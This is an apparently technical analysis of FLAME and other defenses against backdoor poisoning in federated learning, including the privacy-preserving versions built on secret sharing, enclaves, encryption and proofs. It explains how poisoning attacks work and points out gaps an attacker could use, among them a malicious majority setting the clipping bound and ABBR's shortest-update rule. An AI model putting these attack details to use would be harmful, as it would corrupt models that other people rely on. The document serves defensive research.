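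They also ran FLAME on CIFAR-10 and found no sign that splitting the trigger helps an attacker evade it. The full trigger succeeded 27.7% of the time when four attackers trained on the whole pattern and 8.8% when each trained on a piece, and FLAME accepted a slightly smaller share of the split attack's updates. They checked 15 papers that use DBA as a standard test, including FLAME's, and none measured whether individual pieces still worked. The 3.2% success rate that Nguyen and colleagues reported for DBA therefore applies only to the full trigger.

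## How do filtering, clipping and noise work together against backdoors?

FLAME combines filtering with clipping and noise, so it can stop a backdoor without identifying every poisoned update. In each round, the aggregator rejects updates that point in unusual directions, shortens the long ones among the rest, averages the accepted updates and adds random noise to the result. Nguyen and colleagues designed the filter to catch the most damaging updates and rely on clipping and noise to deal with the rest.

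### The algorithm step by step

The aggregator computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients, or 4,950 distances for 100 clients. Scaling an update up doesn't change its cosine distance from other updates, but it can change the distance between the complete models $W_i$, which the paper's formula uses. Nguyen and colleagues' argument that an attacker cannot change the distances by scaling therefore holds only for updates. Suppose the old global model is (10, 0), an honest client's update is (0, 1) and an attacker's is (0, 4). The two updates have a cosine distance of 0, but the complete models, (10, 1) and (10, 4), have a distance of about 0.04. A client with exactly the opposite update, (0, −1), would have a complete model only 0.02 from the honest one. A filter that used the printed formula would therefore place the scaled update farther from the honest one than the opposite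 update. Two programmers could follow the same paper and build filters that reject different clients, depending on whether they compared updates or complete models.

The aggregator then runs HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, on the distances. HDBSCAN links the closest clients first and gradually joins them into larger groups. FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to $n/2 + 1$, rounded down, which is 51 for 100 clients. Among the groups of at least that size, HDBSCAN chooses the one with the most even density. Two separate groups of 51 cannot fit among 100 clients, so HDBSCAN selects one majority group and treats everyone outside it as an outlier. The filter therefore doesn't require an estimate of how far apart honest updates usually lie.

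Next, the aggregator measures the length of each update and takes the median as its clipping bound:

$$e_i = \|W_i - G_{t-1}\|, \qquad S_t = \mathrm{median}(e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

The median covers all $n$ clients, including those the filter rejected, in case some of them were honest. As long as most clients are honest, the attacker can move this bound only between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates. If 40 of 100 clients send very long updates, for example, the median rises to about the 84th percentile of the honest lengths, so Nguyen and colleagues' claim that the adversary cannot influence the bound is a little too strong.

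The aggregator recalculates the bound in every round because honest updates get shorter as training proceeds. A fixed bound is hard to choose. On the IoT traffic, a bound of 10 let the attack succeed 100% of the time once the poisoned data rate reached 35%, while a bound of 0.5 made the model useless. Nguyen and colleagues also tried bounds of 0.5 and 1.5 times the median, but the median worked best.

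The aggregator clips each of the $L$ accepted models and averages them:

$$W_i^c = G_{t-1} + (W_i - G_{t-1}) \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S_t}{e_i}\right), \qquad G_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} W_i^c$$

An update shorter than the bound stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to the bound without changing direction.

Finally, the aggregator adds an independent random number to every weight, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0:

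$$G_t^* = G_t + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S_t$$

The noise shrinks along with the clipping bound as training proceeds. The noise factor $\lambda$ is 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for IoT traffic. Nguyen and colleagues justify the noise with a theorem about differential privacy, a guarantee that the output of a randomized computation depends little on any one record or client. However, they had found the same values of $\lambda$ by experiment in the earlier FLGUARD paper. An aggregator without poisoned examples could not do this for a new dataset.

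### An example with five clients

Suppose the aggregator compares updates rather than complete models, and each update has only two numbers. Three honest clients send updates of length 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 at angles of −5°, 0° and 5°. One attacker sends an update of length 2 at 90°. Another sends one of length 4 at 10°, almost the same direction as the honest updates.

With five clients, the minimum cluster size is three. The honest clients and the attacker at 10° are each 5° from their nearest neighbor, a cosine distance of about 0.004. The attacker at 90° is 80° from its nearest neighbor, a distance of about 0.83. The filter rejects that attacker and accepts the other four clients.

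The median of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 2 and 4 is 1.1, so the honest updates stay as they are. The aggregator multiplies the surviving malicious update by 1.1/4, or 0.275, which shortens it from 4 to 1.1. The table shows how each step changes the average, before any noise. "Forward" is the part of the average that points at 0°, and "sideways" is the part at 90°.

| Rule | Forward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
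| Average of the three honest updates | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Plain average of all five | 1.39 | 0.54 |
| Filtering only | 1.73 | 0.18 |
| Clipping only | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Filtering and clipping | 1.02 | 0.05 |

Filtering alone makes the forward part worse than in the plain average, because the long update has a quarter of the weight instead of a fifth. Clipping alone leaves the attacker's update at 90° in the average. With both steps, the result is only about 0.05 from the honest average.

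Noise then moves each of the two numbers slightly. At the higher setting of $\lambda$, $\sigma$ is 0.011, which is too small to hide a sideways shift of 0.05. But with only four accepted clients, a single attacker has an unusually large influence. With 51, the same clipped update would shift the average sideways by only 0.004, which is less than the noise.

### How much noise FLAME adds

In a real model, the noise is large overall but small in any particular direction. When each of $p$ weights receives noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{p}$. FLAME's image classifier has about 2.7 million weights, so the noise is about 1.6 times as long as the longest update that clipping permits. It is about 4.5 times as long in the word predictor and 7 times as long in the intrusion detector.

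The typical size of the noise in any single direction is only $\sigma$. One clipped update among 51 accepted clients can contribute up to $S_t/51$ to the average, or about 0.02$S_t$. That is 20 times $\sigma$ in the image classifier and twice $\sigma$ in the intrusion detector. Noise therefore disturbs every weight a little rather than cancelling a poisoned update, and Nguyen and colleagues expect this to make the model less responsive to poisoned examples. So filtering, clipping and averaging probably do more than noise to protect the image classifier, unless the backdoor is unusually fragile.

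### Strong poison and weak poison

FLAME depends on a trade-off that the attacker faces. Training hard on a backdoor makes the update easier for the filter to detect, while training lightly leaves a weaker backdoor that clipping and noise can remove more easily.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the combination on IoT traffic by varying the poisoned data rate over its full range. The filter reliably found the poisoned models when the rate was above about 13% but failed below that. Clipping and noise removed the backdoor at low rates but became less effective as the rate rose. With all three steps, the attack success rate stayed close to 0% throughout.

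The trade-off does not guarantee that the protections overlap. If the filter had caught only poisoning rates of at least 30%, and clipping and noise had failed above 20%, an attacker could have succeeded by poisoning 25% of the data. The 13% figure comes from one model, one attack and traffic from one type of device, a smart weather station. An aggregator with other data would need poisoned examples to find its own figure.

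The filter also failed in some cases where the poison was much stronger. In another FLGUARD experiment, a quarter of the clients were malicious and half of their training data was poisoned. The attacker wanted the intrusion detector to ignore Mirai's scanning for new victims. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the attack for 24 device types. The table gives, in percent, the average attack success rate and the results for the three types on which the filter alone failed.

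| Device type | No defense | Clipping and noise | Filter only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 types | 100.0 | 83.7 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Netatmo camera | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Netatmo weather station | 100.0 | 94.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Withings baby monitor | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Here the filter failed on the weather station at a poisoned data rate of 50%, although the 13% figure came from the same type of device. The number of rounds or other settings may explain the difference. An attacker's poisoned data rate alone does not predict whether the filter will work.

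The same three rows are some of the best evidence for combining the steps. Neither the filter alone nor clipping and noise alone came close to stopping these attacks, but together they reduced the success rate to 0%, probably because the filter removed enough malicious clients for clipping and noise to handle the rest.

The defense reduced main-task accuracy much more for some devices than for others. The average across device types fell only from 96.1% without a defense to 94.5% with all three steps, but accuracy fell from 86.6% to 68.0% for a printer and from 95.3% to 76.9% for a smart speaker. The printer's detector was then wrong about nearly a third of ordinary inputs.

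FLAME can also slow training slightly. In a test with only honest clients and six device types, the model needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds, and at most four, to reach 99% of the accuracy it had without the defense.

### How filtering and clipping reduce the need for noise

Noise alone can remove a backdoor, but it may ruin the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested three fixed noise levels on IoT traffic with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. They recorded the attack success rate and main-task accuracy, shown here in percent.

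| Steps used | Attack success, $\sigma = 0.01$ | Attack success, $\sigma = 0.08$ | Attack success, $\sigma = 0.10$ | Accuracy, $\sigma = 0.01$ | Accuracy, $\sigma = 0.08$ | Accuracy, $\sigma = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 100.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 54.2 |
| Filter and noise | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| All three | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.6 |

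Noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at the highest noise level, where accuracy was 54.2%. With filtering and clipping added, a tenth as much noise removed it completely, and accuracy was 100%.

The experiment does not include a run with filtering and clipping but no noise. At the lowest noise level, the filter had already brought the attack success rate to 0%, so it may have done this without any contribution from the noise. It is also hard to explain why accuracy rose from 80.5% to 100% when Nguyen and colleagues added clipping at this noise level, because clipping only shortens updates and the noise stayed the same.

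How a defender sets the three steps matters too. Nguyen and colleagues tested a simple combination on CIFAR-10 that sorts clients into two groups with k-means, clips updates to a fixed length of 1.0 and adds noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. The attack succeeded 51.9% of the time, and main-task accuracy was 60.2%. In the same setting, FLAME had an attack success rate of 0% and an accuracy of 89.9%.

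This comparison supports FLAME as a whole, but it changes the clustering method, the clipping bound and the noise level together, so it is unclear which change helped most. K-means may explain much of the surviving backdoor, because it uses a fixed number of clusters. The noise may account for some of the lost accuracy, because it stays the same even when honest updates become short.

### Results against published attacks

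FLAME reduced the success rate of the constrain-and-scale attack to 0% on text, images and IoT traffic, while four earlier defenses each failed on at least two of the three. Nguyen and colleagues also tested FLAME against DBA, the edge-case attack and projected gradient descent (PGD). The edge-case attack uses trigger inputs that are rare in honest clients' data, so ordinary training does little to correct the model's answers to them. PGD repeatedly pulls the poisoned model back to within a set distance of the global model during training. All results are in percent.

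| Attack and dataset | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, FLAME | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBA, CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 3.2 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| DBA, handwritten digits | 99.3 | 0.5 | 87.9 | 97.3 |
| DBA, Tiny-ImageNet | 97.0 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 56.4 |
| Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 0.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |

DBA had even less effect than its success rates suggest. Before the attack, the CIFAR-10 model already gave the attacker's answer on 2.4% of trigger inputs by mistake, and the attack raised that rate by less than one percentage point. On the handwritten digits and on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small images in 200 classes, the attack did not change the rate.

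Nguyen and colleagues state that FLAME reduces main-task accuracy by less than 0.4% in all experiments, but their results for two attacks contradict this. Accuracy was 5 points lower with FLAME than without a defense under the edge-case attack, and 3.7 points lower under PGD. This loss isn't negligible, though an aggregator might accept it in return for a much safer model.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested FLAME against many different backdoors. They planted five in the word predictor, including one that completed "pasta from astoria tastes" with "delicious", and FLAME cut the success rate of each from 100% to 0%. For the intrusion detector, they used 13 kinds of Mirai activity, and FLAME again brought every success rate to 0%.

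For images, Nguyen and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the model mistake one CIFAR-10 class for another. The defense reduced the attacks' average success rate from 53.9% to 2.5%. The standard deviation was then 5.8 points, more than twice the average, so the rate must have been well above 2.5% for some pairs. They attribute the remaining successes to the model's ordinary mistakes. That seems reasonable for similar classes such as cats and dogs, but checking it would require an unattacked model's error rate for each pair.

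FLAME also worked against an untargeted attack, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 46.7% without a defense and to 91.3% with FLAME.

### Attacks adjusted to FLAME

Attacks published before FLAME don't fully test it, because an attacker who knows the defense can look for its weak points. Nguyen and colleagues tried injecting several backdoors at once. They also tried two ways of deceiving the filter, both on IoT traffic.

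In the model alignment test, the attacker tried to remove the gap between honest and poisoned models. Of the 200 clients, 80 were malicious, and each of these poisoned a random share of its data between 5% and 20%. The poisoned models therefore ranged continuously from nearly honest to clearly suspicious, so the clustering algorithm had no obvious place to separate them from the honest ones.

The reported rates imply that FLAME's filter accepted models from about 75 of the 80 malicious clients but only about 37 of the 120 honest ones, which raised the malicious share from 40% to about 67%. When Nguyen and colleagues used the filter alone, the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

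With clipping and noise added, the attack success rate was 0% and main-task accuracy was 100%. Honest clients were a minority of those accepted and could not have outvoted the attackers, so clipping and noise must have stopped the backdoor. This is the clearest evidence that FLAME can stop a backdoor even when its filter fails. Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise, but they did not test clipping and noise separately in this attack. They also tried only one range of poisoned data rates. An attacker who knew that two thirds of the accepted models would be malicious might have kept strengthening the poison until either the filter or the noise stopped it.

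In the other test, the attacker added random noise to the poisoned models to disguise them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.034 changed the cosine distances without weakening the backdoor much, but the attack success rate against FLAME was still 0%. This is less surprising than the model alignment result, since random changes to hundreds of thousands of weights tend to make models less alike.

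Other researchers designed attacks against FLAME, and Nguyen and colleagues answered two of them in an extended version of the paper in 2023. Jing Xu and colleagues had considered only FLAME's clustering step when they claimed that their attack on models of networks such as social graphs could get past the defense. They revised the claim after Nguyen and colleagues contacted them.

Haoyang Li and colleagues designed the other attack, 3DFed, and reported success rates between 96% and nearly 100% against FLAME. The attack limits the length of the poisoned update and adds noise masks and decoy models. Nguyen and colleagues argue that its designers considered only FLAME's clipping, and that an attacker cannot easily keep an update below a bound that changes every round. They reran the attack at least 50 times per setting with its original code, starting from models with different amounts of prior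 training.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack success rate was below 1%. On CIFAR-10, it was 53.9% after 200 epochs (passes over the data) of prior training and 9.9% after 400 or more, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give. On handwritten digits, it rose from 19.1% to 29.2% as prior training increased from 10 to 50 epochs.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that FLAME effectively repels the attack, but an attack success rate of 53.9% falls short of their original paper's goal of eliminating the backdoor. They also write that the attack becomes much less successful as the model approaches its final state. This matches the CIFAR-10 results, but the digit results show the opposite trend. The replication shows that 3DFed is less reliable against FLAME than its designers reported. It also suggests that FLAME may be more vulnerable early in training, at least on CIFAR-10, where most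 of Nguyen and colleagues' own image tests began with a nearly finished model.

### When half or more of the clients are malicious

FLAME stops working once malicious clients make up half of the clients in a round. Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 25% to 60% on all three kinds of data. Below 50%, the attack success rate was 0%. At 50%, the filter accepted every model. Above 50%, most of the models it accepted were poisoned, and the attack succeeded.

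A malicious majority also defeats clipping and noise, because it can choose the clipping bound, which is the median update length. If three of five clients are malicious and send updates of length 4, the median is 4 and the aggregator clips none of their updates. The noise grows with the median, but the poisoned updates grow just as much, so the added noise gives no extra protection. Clipping and noise can make up for a filter that accepts too many attackers, as in the model alignment test, but only while most of the clients who set the median are honest.

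On the image data, the filter still rejected some malicious clients when they were in the majority. Each had different data, so their poisoned models also differed and did not all fit into one dense group, though enough did for the attack to succeed.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested rounds of different sizes. The server randomly selected between 60 and 90 clients per round from a population of 100 that included 25 attackers, and the attack success rate was 0% in every round. This shows that FLAME tolerates clients joining and leaving between rounds, but it is weak evidence about the danger of small rounds, because even if all 25 attackers had been in a round of 60, they would have made up only 42% of it.

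## How can a backdoor defense run on updates that nobody may see?

The private versions of FLGUARD and the later FLAME have to filter, clip and average the clients' updates without showing them to a server. Nguyen and colleagues therefore split each client's model between two servers. The servers run the defense using secure two-party computation, which lets two parties compute a function of data split between them without either seeing the data.

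### Calculating with split numbers

A client hides a number by splitting it into two random-looking shares that add up to it. Suppose the servers calculate modulo 100, so that 107 becomes 7. A client with a weight of 7 sends a random number, say 62, to the first server and 45 to the second, because 62 + 45 = 107. Each share by itself is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the weight is.

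The servers can add shared numbers without communicating. If another client splits the weight 5 into 91 and 14, the first server adds 62 and 91 to get 53, and the second adds 45 and 14 to get 59. These are shares of 12, the sum of the two weights.

Multiplication takes some preparation. The servers first generate shares of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $a$ and $b$ are random and $c = ab$. To multiply $x$ by $y$, they reveal only the differences $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, which give nothing away because $a$ and $b$ are secret. They then use

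$$xy = c + db + ea + de$$

With $x = 7$, $y = 5$, $a = 3$ and $b = 8$, the differences are 4 and −3, and the formula gives 24 + 32 − 9 − 12 = 35. Both servers know $d$ and $e$, so each can calculate its own share of the result. But every multiplication uses up a fresh set of random numbers and requires messages between the servers, so multiplying takes far more work than adding.

The servers mostly use garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1986, for divisions, square roots and comparisons. One server writes the calculation as a circuit of logic gates and gives each wire two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. For an AND gate, it encrypts the correct output key under each of the four possible pairs of input keys. The other server holds one key per input wire, so it can decrypt only one of the four encrypted keys. It uses that key in the next gate without knowing whether it stands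 for 0 or 1. The servers translate keys back into bits only for the final output.

XOR gates need no encryption in modern versions of this method. Nguyen and colleagues used this to design a circuit for square roots. They configured commercial chip-design software to treat XOR gates as taking up no space and causing no delay, so it searched for a circuit with few AND gates.

### The private protocol step by step

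After training, each client splits every weight of its local model into two shares and sends one to each server. Any two shares add up to some number, so a malicious client cannot disrupt the protocol with a faulty split. It can only submit a bad model, as it could without the encryption.

| Step | How the servers compute it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distances between all pairs of clients | Additions and multiplications on shares, divisions and roots in garbled circuits | Nothing |
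| Clustering | Garbled circuits | Whether a trial radius gives a cluster of the right size and, at the end, which clients the filter accepts |
| Update lengths, median and clipping | A mixture of shares and garbled circuits | Nothing |
| Sum of the accepted models | Additions on shares | Nothing yet |
| New global model | The second server sends its share of the sum to the first, which computes the average and adds noise | The first server learns the sum before noise |

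The private version of FLAME replaces plain FLAME's HDBSCAN clustering with the simpler DBSCAN, which looks for clients with many neighbors within a fixed radius. This avoids building HDBSCAN's tree of shortest connections, which requires heavy computation. The right radius depends on how similar the updates are, which the servers cannot see, so they try larger and smaller values until one cluster contains exactly $n/2 + 1$ clients.

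The 2021 description also sets the clipping bound to the median length of the accepted clients' updates, whereas plain FLAME uses the median over all clients. This makes no difference as long as most accepted clients are honest. But in the model alignment attack, about two thirds of the accepted clients were malicious. In this version, they would have controlled the median and could have raised the clipping bound as far as they liked.

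### What the servers still learn

Both servers see which clients the filter accepted in each round, and this can reveal something about a client's training data. The filter also rejects honest clients whose data are unusual. If it rejects the same hospital round after round, the servers can infer that the hospital's patients probably differ from most other hospitals' patients. Nguyen and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that the servers can tell who submitted a suspicious model but learn nothing about that client's training data.

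One server also sees the sum of the accepted models before noise is added, so the noise protects nobody from that server, but it does affect what clients and outsiders can learn from the finished model. Nguyen and colleagues mention that the servers could instead add the noise by secure computation, which would take more computing resources. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered whole sentences from the average of four small clients, but the sum of 51 accepted clients should reveal much less.

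The search for the radius also leaks a little information. Nguyen and colleagues count two bits, which show whether a cluster has the right size and whether the limits of the search have changed. If the servers get these bits at every step, they may be able to narrow down the radius and learn roughly how similar the clients' updates are.

### Rejecting nearly half of the clients

With 100 clients, the private filter always keeps 51 and rejects 49. On the Reddit data, where 10 clients were malicious, it therefore rejected at least 39 of the 90 honest clients, only slightly worse than the 35 rejected by plain FLAME. On the IoT traffic, with about 25 malicious clients, the private filter would reject at least 24 honest ones, compared with 17 for plain FLAME.

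The difference is greatest when nobody is attacking, because HDBSCAN can then accept every client, while the private version still rejects 49 honest clients in every round.

A stricter filter can also be safer. On CIFAR-10, the private version of FLAME rejected every poisoned model, while about 14% of the models that plain FLAME accepted were poisoned. Nguyen and colleagues found that the private version still stopped the backdoors on all three datasets, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

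The two filters select clients differently. HDBSCAN can follow a chain of neighbors, so two accepted clients may be far apart if others fill the space between them. The private version's search ends with little more than one client and its 50 nearest neighbors. That should make it harder for an attacker to reach the accepted group through a chain of slightly poisoned models, but it also favors honest clients near the center of the group over those at its edge.

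### Hours for one round

Nguyen and colleagues measured the private version on two servers joined by a local connection of 10 gigabits per second. A round with 50 clients and the CIFAR-10 model, which has 2.7 million weights, took less than 13 minutes. A round with 100 clients and the Reddit word predictor, which has 20 million weights, took about 6 hours, and the servers exchanged about 10 terabytes of data. The private version was up to a thousand times slower than the plain one.

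The main reason is that the servers compare every pair of clients, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons of about one multiplication per weight each. The CIFAR-10 round had 1,225 pairs and needed about 3.3 billion multiplications. The Reddit round had 4,950 pairs and needed about 99 billion, or 30 times as many, which is close to the ratio between the two running times. Doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples the work, while doubling the size of the model doubles it.

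Nguyen and colleagues trained the word predictor for 5,000 rounds, which would take about three and a half years at six hours per round. They argue that phones are often offline and that the servers could do their calculations during these delays. This would save some time, but the clients cannot begin the next round until the servers have finished the new global model.

The fast local connection is also hard to reconcile with the trust assumption, because competing companies would probably not put their servers side by side. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, just sending 10 terabytes would take about 22 hours.

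### Comparing compressed updates

A more recent design, ABBR, keeps the two servers but makes comparing models much less work. Zhang, Fang and colleagues introduced it in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025). ABBR compresses each client's model to a few thousand numbers before measuring distances. The servers use the compressed versions to decide which clients to accept, then add up those clients' full models.

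The compression is a random projection. Both servers use a common seed to generate the same matrix $P$, whose entries are +1 or −1, and multiply the hidden models by it. If a model consists of the shares $s_1$ and $s_2$, then

$$(s_1 + s_2)P = s_1P + s_2P$$

so each server can compress its own share without sending anything. Distances between the compressed models are approximately proportional to the original distances. With 32 clients, Zhang and colleagues used 2,332 numbers per client, which is enough to keep the error in squared distances within 10% with high probability. For a model with 11 million weights, each comparison then needs about 4,700 times fewer multiplications.

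The table shows the total time for one round with a model of 2.8 million weights. This time includes preparing random numbers, which the servers can do before the clients send anything.

| Clients | Pairs of clients | Private FLAME, seconds | ABBR with FLAME's filter, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 120 | 1,140 | 17 |
| 32 | 496 | 3,995 | 48 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 16,485 | 151 |
| 128 | 8,128 | More than 30,000 | 533 |

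With 32 clients and 11 million weights, ABBR reduced the time from about four hours to 133 seconds and the traffic from about 17 terabytes to less than 4 gigabytes.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the improvement. Zhang and colleagues' version of private FLAME took 67 minutes for 32 clients, but Nguyen and colleagues had reported less than 13 minutes for 50 clients and a model of almost the same size. Zhang and colleagues' version is about 12 times slower per multiplication, perhaps because the two groups used different machines or counted preparation time differently. ABBR is still much faster than Nguyen and colleagues' original, handling 64 clients in two and a half minutes.

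Compression can cause the filter to misjudge clients near the boundary of the accepted group, so ABBR shortens long updates more than FLAME does. It scales any accepted update longer than the median down to the length of the shortest update in the round. Zhang and colleagues measured both attack success and accuracy, and they report almost the same robustness as without compression.

This rule seems to create a new weakness, because the shortest update can come from a malicious client. If one client returns the global model unchanged, its update has length 0. Every accepted update longer than the median then shrinks to zero, while a poisoned update slightly shorter than the median keeps its full influence. FLAME's median avoids this problem because a single client can hardly move it.

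ABBR also reveals the factor by which it shortens each update. Zhang and colleagues argue that a server cannot work out the lengths from these factors, but it can calculate the ratio between the lengths of any two shortened updates. They say the servers could keep the factors secret with little overhead.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read. The processor also certifies to others exactly which program is running there, which is called attestation. Clients can then encrypt their updates for a server's enclave, which decrypts them and applies an ordinary defense. FLAME could keep HDBSCAN there, since the enclave does not need to work on shares.

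*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) puts enclaves on the clients as well as the server. Each client's enclave receives the other clients' models and runs them on the client's own data. The enclave checks for unusual changes in the network's hidden layers, on the theory that an attacker cannot plant a backdoor without changing how some neurons behave. The client never sees the models, so it cannot use them for inference attacks.

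Malicious clients can still give false feedback, so the server groups the clients' reports by similarity before relying on them. Like FLAME, the method assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Rieger and colleagues report that in backdoor tests it correctly identified every poisoned and every honest model in a wide range of settings, including some in which clients had completely different data. A client took an average of 29.5 seconds to check 20 models.

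CrowdGuard uses more information than a filter based only on updates, but it still cannot distinguish an honest client from a malicious one if both submit the same model. It also requires an enclave on every client, which is reasonable for hospitals with powerful computers but difficult for cheap household devices.

An enclave does not make the server's owner harmless. In Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, the owner can block messages to the enclave or restart it from an earlier saved state. These two powers are enough to reveal a client's update. Suppose the enclave averages three updates of 3, 5 and 4 and publishes the result, 4. The owner returns the enclave to its earlier state, withholds the second update and gets an average of 3.5. Three times 4 minus twice 3.5 is 5, the missing update. With $k$ clients and averages $G_1$ and $G_2$, the general formula is

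$$W_j = kG_1 - (k-1)G_2$$

Krum is vulnerable too, because its output is one client's complete update. The owner can remove clients one at a time until the output changes, which indicates whose update it was, and then repeat this with the others. Wu and colleagues give the worst case as $(k-1)!$ runs, but the procedure they describe seems to need only about $k^2/2$, or roughly 1,225 runs for 50 clients, which would make the attack far more practical.

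The owner can also rerun the random selection of clients until it favors an attacker. In the earlier example, where each round has ten clients and 30% of the population is malicious, an owner working with the attacker would need about seven tries to get a round without an honest majority. FLAME's filter would then fail even though the enclave had run it correctly.

DIST-FL prevents this by using several servers, each with an enclave. Most of the servers must have honest owners. They record each round's random choices and results in a shared log that nobody can rewind. One server leads the round and tells the others which updates it has received, and they supply any that are missing. It can start averaging only after enough servers have confirmed the list that at least one of them must be honest.

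Wu and colleagues simulated an owner who excluded every client with pictures of trucks. The model trained with a single enclave recognized 12.5% of trucks, while the model trained with DIST-FL recognized 84.0%. Training with DIST-FL took about 2,350 seconds, almost twice as long as with one enclave. A system based on secure multi-party computation had reached 39% accuracy after 2,097 seconds, although it was slightly faster than DIST-FL for the smallest model.

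Wu and colleagues did not test backdoors planted by clients. They say standard robust rules inside the enclave can "readily" neutralize these backdoors, but the failures of Krum, AFA, Auror and FoolsGold suggest otherwise. Wu and colleagues also exclude side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from an enclave through clues such as timing, and assume the processor's own protections prevent them.

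### Calculating on encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses it with two or more servers that share the decryption key. All the servers must cooperate to decrypt anything, so a single honest server should be enough to keep the updates secret.

Comparing encrypted numbers is slow, so the servers decrypt disguised versions and compare those. Every client multiplies its update by the same secret number $r$ while both are encrypted. For Krum, the servers then calculate squared distances, which are $r^2$ times their true values. If the true values are 1, 4 and 9 and $r$ is 7, the servers see 49, 196 and 441. The order is the same, so Krum selects the same client. However, the servers can see that the second value is four times the first.

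The protocol as published appears to reveal much more than this. Each client publishes a value $g^u$ for every weight $u$, where $g$ is public, so that others can check the servers' calculations. A weight rounded to 20 bits has only about a million possible values, so anyone could calculate $g^u$ for all of them and find the match. Recovering $u$ would be infeasible if the set of possible values were astronomically large.

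FLTrust, another of the supported rules, lets the servers learn the direction of each client's whole update. They decrypt the client's individual weights, multiplied by $r$ and by numbers they already know, and can divide out the known numbers. Many gradient inversion attacks compare only directions, so hiding the length offers little protection. Kasyap and colleagues add random numbers to the disguised values, but these must be too small to change the values' order, so they can't hide much.

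The computation and communication required depend heavily on the rule. A simple limit on the size of updates took about one second to compute for a model of 818,000 weights. Krum compares every pair of updates, so it needed 13 gigabytes of communication for 100 clients and only 100,000 weights. Kasyap and colleagues write that their framework could also run FLAME, but they did not build that version.

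When Krum, FLTrust and another rule were tested against a backdoor attack with up to 40% malicious clients, accuracy hardly fell. This is poor evidence that the rules stopped the backdoor, since a backdoor is supposed to leave accuracy unchanged. If the encrypted version of Krum selects the same clients as the ordinary one, it is just as vulnerable to the constrain-and-scale attack.

### Proving that hidden data obey a rule

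A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Two earlier systems, RoFL and EIFFeL, combine such proofs with secure aggregation. Each client proves that its hidden update is within a limit, such as a maximum length, and the server learns only the sum of the updates. Both systems need just one server, but the proofs can be slow. In Kasyap and colleagues' comparison, RoFL took 278 seconds for a model of 62,000 weights and 4,742 seconds for one of 818,000.

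Limits on hidden numbers are also useful in systems based on shares. If such a system computes modulo 100, the update (10, 0) has a squared length of 100, which wraps around to 0. Clipping would leave this long update unchanged because its computed length is 0. The servers never see the numbers and cannot notice the error, so a private protocol has to check that every weight is within an allowed range.

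A proof about a single update cannot show how that update compares with other clients' updates. The limits in RoFL and EIFFeL can therefore replace clipping but not FLAME's filter, and a poisoned update within the limit still passes. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with 24 types of device, clipping and noise without a filter did little to stop the attacks.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs to check the server. Clients publish commitments, which fix their updates without revealing them. Each commitment includes a fresh random number, so nobody can find the weight it hides by trying every possible value. The server rejects updates whose direction is too far from the average and proves that it applied this rule correctly to every client's commitment.

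The public does not learn the individual updates, which clients the server rejected, or how many it rejected, so an attacker gets no direct feedback about how close a poisoned update came to the limit. But the server sees every update in full. Lesaignoux and colleagues leave privacy from the server for later work, so their design protects against a server that cheats but not against one that follows the protocol and tries to learn about clients from their updates.

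A simplified filter reduces the computation needed for the proofs. It compares each client with the average, which takes $n$ comparisons for $n$ clients instead of one for every pair, and it squares both sides of the test to avoid square roots. At the scale studied, the server could produce the proofs, and others could check them, within minutes. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under several poisoning attacks, but this figure again does not measure how often a backdoor would succeed.

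The simpler filter has an apparent gap, because clients scale their updates to the same length for the comparison, but the server restores the original lengths before averaging and does not clip them. In the earlier example with five clients, the filter would accept the malicious update of length 4 at 10° and count it at full length. An optional step, which gives more weight to clients closer to the average direction, would increase this attacker's influence. The other attacker, at 90°, pulls the average toward itself, so the accepted attacker ends up closer to the average than any honest client and gets 64% of the weight.

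### Sharing updates among the clients

In Egger and Bitar's scheme, clients split their updates among one another, so it needs neither a second server nor special hardware. Its privacy guarantee is information-theoretic, meaning it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

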